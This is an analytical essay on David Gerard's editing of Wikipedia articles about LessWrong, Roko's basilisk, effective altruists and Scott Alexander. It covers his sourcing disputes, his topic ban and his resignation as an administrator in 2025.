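Roko's basilisk got into the Wikipedia article without help from Gerard's friends. David Auerbach wrote about it for *Slate* in July 2014, and another administrator, Sandstein, added a section on it. Gerard first edited that section the next day. According to TracingWoodgrains, he went on to edit the article more often than anyone else and to add the most substance to it.

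In 2015 he cut a large block of favourable description, arguing that an encyclopedia article "should not read like publicity material". He removed the list of related articles and later tried to restore it with a single entry, RationalWiki. After other editors merged the basilisk section into the site's history, he made it a separate section again. When a new team took over LessWrong in 2018 and announced a redesign, he deleted the news for lack of a reliable source.

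He also fought to keep a statement implying that the taboo on discussing the basilisk had lasted five years. He lost, waited six months and put it back. His opponents said that people had been discussing the subject normally well before 2015. But Yudkowsky's formal ban lasted until October of that year, and Wikipedia's current article gives its length as five years, so Gerard had the stronger factual case.

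The article's worst sentence about the basilisk, which appeared in it at one time, said that Yudkowsky "had stated that it caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns". A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three citations and found that none of them supported this. The closest support was a New York *Observer* report, cited elsewhere in the article, of a rumour that moderators had deleted the thread after one reader had a breakdown. That rumour seemed to come from Roko's remark about someone at Yudkowsky's institute who had terrible nightmares.

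Someone defending the sentence replied that nobody had produced a denial from Yudkowsky that would meet Wikipedia's standards of evidence. But the burden of proof is on the editor who wants to include a claim, who has to show that a source makes it. Nobody has to refute the claim to remove it. The sentence shows that the article was bad, but since nobody in the argument identified who wrote it, it doesn't necessarily show bad conduct by Gerard. Still, he had been guarding the page closely enough to remove a redesign because it had no source. Editors have since replaced the claim with the milder statement that Yudkowsky was concerned the post might distress readers.

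Small choices like these can matter a lot to an obscure group, because Wikipedia is often the first thing people read about it. One LessWrong user recalled a friend saying that everyone on the site was an idiot because of the "basilisk thing". The user suspected that the friend had read only the Wikipedia article, which presented the basilisk as almost the only thing anyone on LessWrong had discussed.

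### Effective altruists and others

Gerard's edits on effective altruists were fewer and smaller. When Kelsey Piper was becoming known at Vox, he tried to get the article about her deleted. He put warning notices on the article about Diana Fleischman, an evolutionary biologist and effective altruist, questioning her notability and complaining of puffery. In 2023 he did the same to the article about Aella, a rationalist writer.

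Gerard again asked for help at the fringe theories noticeboard when he wanted to keep a man caught up in a minor scandal on a list of prominent effective altruists. He wrote that effective altruism belonged at the noticeboard because its followers kept rating "give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk" as an excellent cause. This was either a joke or false. Effective altruists do pay for research on the dangers of AI, but that has nothing to do with appeasing the basilisk.

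But Gerard could be just as hard on the movement's opponents. He deleted the article about Émile Torres, probably effective altruism's best-known hostile critic, and locked the page so that only administrators could recreate it. In a footnote, TracingWoodgrains takes this as a sign that Gerard was fed up with Torres. It may also mean that Gerard had a low opinion of articles about minor internet figures.

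TracingWoodgrains's clearest illustration of Gerard's method is the article about Brendan Eich, a co-founder of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Gerard had created the article. Eich had given money to a campaign against gay marriage in 2008, and after another editor added this in 2012, Gerard repeatedly stopped people from removing it. He edited the article 19 times in the first few months of 2014, when Eich became Mozilla's chief executive and quickly stepped down over the donation. Gerard expanded the account of the controversy and removed older links about Eich's technical work. In 2019 and 2020 he fought to have the summary box list opposition to same-sex marriage among the things Eich was known for. The controversy was international news, so it belonged in the article. Most of the edits are defensible individually, but TracingWoodgrains objects that they all drew attention to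 the controversy.

### Removing unreliable sources

The wider charge is about Gerard's clean-up of Wikipedia's citations. In 2017 editors banned the *Daily Mail* as a source and then began to rate many other outlets. By TracingWoodgrains's count, Gerard made more than 50,000 edits in the five years or so before July 2024 that removed material citing poorly rated outlets. This is more than 25 a day and about a quarter of all his edits.

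One example is the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative online newspaper that mixes tabloid stories with serious investigations. About a dozen editors discussed it in three short threads, most offering unsupported opinions, and rated it generally unreliable. Gerard then removed material sourced to it from dozens of articles in a few minutes. At that speed he can't have looked for a better source for each statement or considered whether it was true. Other editors complained to administrators more than once, but each time Gerard defended the practice and continued.

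He also took part in the discussions that decide the ratings. TracingWoodgrains accuses him of favouring outlets that share his politics. The ratings below are from July 2024.

| Outlet | Gerard's opinion | Rating by Wikipedia's editors |
|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | A "perfectly normal" news organisation | Reliable, but unclear on politics |
| PinkNews | Highly reliable | Reliable |
| Quillette | Editors should ban it | Unreliable, but not deprecated |
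| The Free Press | Feeds the opinions of conspiracy theorists | Unreliable, but not deprecated |
| Reason | Use with "extreme caution" | Reliable |

The pattern is clearest in the contrast between Gerard's treatment of PinkNews and Reason. PinkNews, which covers LGBT news, had falsely reported that the Scottish politician Joanna Cherry was under investigation for homophobia, and retracted the story after she took legal steps. Gerard said it had handled its mistakes in "an exemplary fashion". His case against Reason, a libertarian magazine, rested on issues published nearly fifty years earlier. On RationalWiki he had written of HuffPost that "the truth is not in them". But he didn't control the outcome. Other editors rejected his view of Reason and were warier than he was of HuffPost's politics coverage.

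Gerard had once warned against this kind of editing. He wrote most of an essay on Wikipedia's procedures, in which he complained that editors treated the reliable sources guideline as "robotic instructions", gutted articles of content and used the guideline as a bludgeon. In 2011 he told LessWrong that anyone who had ever been quoted in a newspaper would laugh in horror at the idea of newspapers as reliable sources. He later held that if something wasn't in a reliable source, "the real world didn't care".

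### Cryptocurrency

The same strictness looks better in his articles on cryptocurrency. Gerard explained the practice in The Signpost (2020), a newspaper about Wikipedia written by its volunteers. Editors who follow the subject accept "no crypto blogs, no crypto news sites". He wrote that these sites look like an ordinary trade press but exist to promote the coins their owners hold. Many publish favourable articles for money, and few turn down a press release that mentions "blockchain". So a company can announce its own success, have a news site reprint the announcement, and then see an editor cite the site as though a reporter had checked the claim. Gerard said that excluding these sites was a working practice, not a written rule, and that it arguably went against his own interest. He has an author page at one crypto news site, Decrypt.

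His own citation of Riggio partly resembles this. In both cases an interested party makes a claim, a sympathetic writer publishes it, and it then appears on Wikipedia as if it came from an independent source. But nobody suggests that Riggio took money, and he wrote a critical essay instead of reprinting an announcement.

The practice keeps out advertisements, but it also keeps out honest projects that no general newspaper would find interesting. A reader raised this problem in the comments on Gerard's blog, where he said that Wikipedia's editors kept rejecting an article about his project. The project processed cryptocurrency payments, which is dull work that only specialist sites would report. Gerard (2020), in *Wikipedia Signpost crypto and bitcoins and blockchains oh no*, replied that a topic covered only in questionable sources is unlikely to be suitable for Wikipedia.

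His persistence has helped Wikipedia too. In 2020 someone kept removing a section on controversies from the article about Brad Garlinghouse, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. The first removals came from an internet address near a Ripple office, and later ones from an account that the *Financial Times* suggested might belong to an employee. Other editors restored the section several times over two months, and then Gerard restored it four times in three weeks. He was a declared enemy of the industry, but he was right to restore the section. He said that if something "looks like corporate whitewashing", editors would treat it as such. The Signpost's *In the media* (2020) agreed with him completely.

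### The case for Gerard

Much of what rationalists dislike about the LessWrong article follows from Wikipedia's rules. When an editor asked in 2019 whether the neoreaction section was necessary, Gerard rightly asked what the reliable sources said. Reporters wrote about the basilisk and neoreaction because those were the strange parts, and hardly any wrote about the thousands of ordinary posts on probability and cognitive bias. An editor who filled that gap from personal knowledge would be doing original research. This defense is weaker for the Riggio citation, because Gerard had helped with the book that Riggio was writing about.

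Gerard also rejects the idea that he and the rationalists are two sides of the same dispute. When people brought up his history of mocking effective altruists, he answered that advocating a fringe movement is "not symmetrical" with not advocating it. The principle is a good one, because if every doctor who had spoken out against homeopathy had to stay away from the article on it, homeopaths would be left to write it. But the argument assumes that effective altruism is fringe, and Gerard himself agrees with the movement's starting point, that some charities do much more good than others. He was also an active opponent with a personal history in the community rather than just a non-advocate, unlike a doctor with a professional opinion of homeopathy.

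Gerard rarely acted alone. Another editor, Sandstein, added the section on the basilisk. TracingWoodgrains names three regular editors who sided with Gerard in arguments about sources, and says they did not need to conspire because they held similar opinions and enjoyed such arguments. Their agreement makes it hard to blame Gerard alone for the ratings. This defence is weaker for the LessWrong article, where PDVk maintained that Gerard was the only person on the discussion page who still thought the neoreaction claim was well founded.

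He did all of this in public. TracingWoodgrains credits him with almost always using his own name and rarely asking anyone to delete the record. Sandifer was also open about their connection, and named him on her site as the main author of RationalWiki's article on the basilisk. Someone running a secret campaign would have used an anonymous account, as many Wikipedia editors legitimately do. But a page history protects readers only if somebody reads it and other editors listen. PDVk objected to the circular sourcing in 2019, but nobody set out the whole chain until five years later.

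## How Wikipedia dealt with the complaints

Gerard had been in trouble with Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee before, over matters unrelated to the rationalists. In late 2009 the committee removed some of his privileges, accusing him of spreading private user data and "failing to maintain proper decorum in public fora". According to *Wikisupremes eject UK Wikispokesman from inner circle* (2009), a mocking report in The Register, the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyer, Mike Godwin, indicated that the decision amounted to defamation. The committee withdrew and erased the decision, so its accusations don't count as findings against Gerard, though he did give up two special permissions. In 2013 the committee formally reprimanded him with an "admonishment" over the article about Chelsea Manning, the soldier who had leaked American military files, but he remained an administrator.

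### The topic ban on Scott Alexander

In June 2020 Scott Alexander took down his blog, Slate Star Codex, because a New York Times reporter planned to publish his legal name. Gerard started editing Wikipedia's article about Alexander that month. He said he had sent the reporter a great deal of material. The *Times* published its article in February 2021, which discussed at length the links between Alexander's readers and neoreaction. That year Gerard faced a complaint that he had a conflict of interest.

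The complaint had a good basis in Wikipedia's rules. Editors treat the *Times* as a reliable source, so anything Gerard persuaded the reporter to print could then be cited on Wikipedia. Even if the reporter used none of it, Gerard had taken part in the story outside Wikipedia and could hardly judge impartially how much space it deserved in Alexander's biography.

In Gerard's defense, reporters often talk to people who also edit Wikipedia, and if every such conversation disqualified an editor, Wikipedia would lose many of the people who know a subject best. A newspaper is also a better safeguard than Adam Riggio's essay was, since a *Times* reporter has editors and can check what an informant sends him. But this defends the newspaper's article more than Gerard's editing, because he could have helped the reporter as much as he liked and left the Wikipedia article to somebody else.

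Whether Wikipedia's stricter rule for biographies applies to Gerard depends on whether he had a significant dispute with Alexander himself. It is debatable whether years of hostility to a community amount to a dispute with each of its writers, but giving a reporter material about one of them comes much closer to a dispute with that person.

The administrator Wugapodes intervened, and the argument ended in a topic ban that barred Gerard from editing about Alexander. He kept his account and his administrator's tools, and he could still edit articles about other rationalists, such as Aella.

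A narrow ban makes sense if the problem was limited to one living person and one newspaper story. But Gerard had a similar tie to the LessWrong article through Riggio's essay, and the ban didn't address that. It also didn't settle whether his edits about Alexander were accurate, so editors could still keep any that the sources supported.

### After the July 2024 article

TracingWoodgrains's article brought the charge of circular sourcing to far more people than PDVk had reached on the LessWrong discussion page in 2019. But Gerard remained an administrator for another year. It isn't clear that any Wikipedia body ever ruled on the article's main charges.

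The charges would have been awkward to rule on. Some of the edits were eight years old, and Wikipedia's policy is that administrators should block people to prevent further harm, not to punish them for the past. Taking away Gerard's administrator tools wouldn't have dealt with most of the complaints either, because he didn't need them to cite Riggio, delete the survey of LessWrong users or remove thousands of citations. He did use them to delete the article about Émile Torres and lock the page.

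Editors can also fix an article without deciding who was to blame for its problems. By November 2026, they had shortened the passage on neoreaction and restored the survey result with a better source. Someone who thought Gerard had acted in good faith could have made the same changes, so they don't show what editors thought of his conduct.

### The recall petition and his resignation

Some administrators had long volunteered to step down if enough editors asked them to, but editors couldn't impose this on the rest. That changed in autumn 2024. Under Wikipedia's administrator recall process, as it stood in August 2025, a recall worked like this:

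1. An editor who believed that an administrator had lost the community's trust could start a petition. The editor needed an established account, and was supposed to try other ways of settling the dispute first.
2. The petition had 30 days to collect 25 signatures. Signers didn't have to give a reason, but nobody could sign more than five active petitions at once.
3. If it succeeded, the administrator had 30 days to ask for the job again. In the usual public discussion, 60% support was enough to keep it. Between 50% and 60%, senior volunteers called bureaucrats judged the result. An administrator could instead stand in a scheduled election and needed 55% there.
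4. If it failed, nobody could start another petition against the same administrator for six months.

The rules also protected administrators from a petition for twelve months after they won or renewed the job. Gerard had been an administrator since 2004, long before the procedure existed.

Gerard resigned as an administrator in July 2025, after an editor opened a petition against him. A resignation closes a petition early, and he probably resigned before this one reached the 25 signatures it needed to succeed. The 1 August list of petitions that had succeeded in the previous 30 days named only one administrator, who wasn't Gerard. Either way, because he resigned, editors never voted on whether he should keep the role.

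Gerard resigned a year after TracingWoodgrains's article, but the article may not have caused his resignation. A petition can be about anything an administrator does, and other editors had complained more than once about his mass removal of citations from articles on many subjects. Even a full set of signatures wouldn't have shown that the signers accepted the charges about LessWrong, since they could sign without explaining why.

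Gerard lost his administrator's tools when he resigned. He could still edit articles and argue about which sources to trust, which is how he had done most of what the rationalists complained about.
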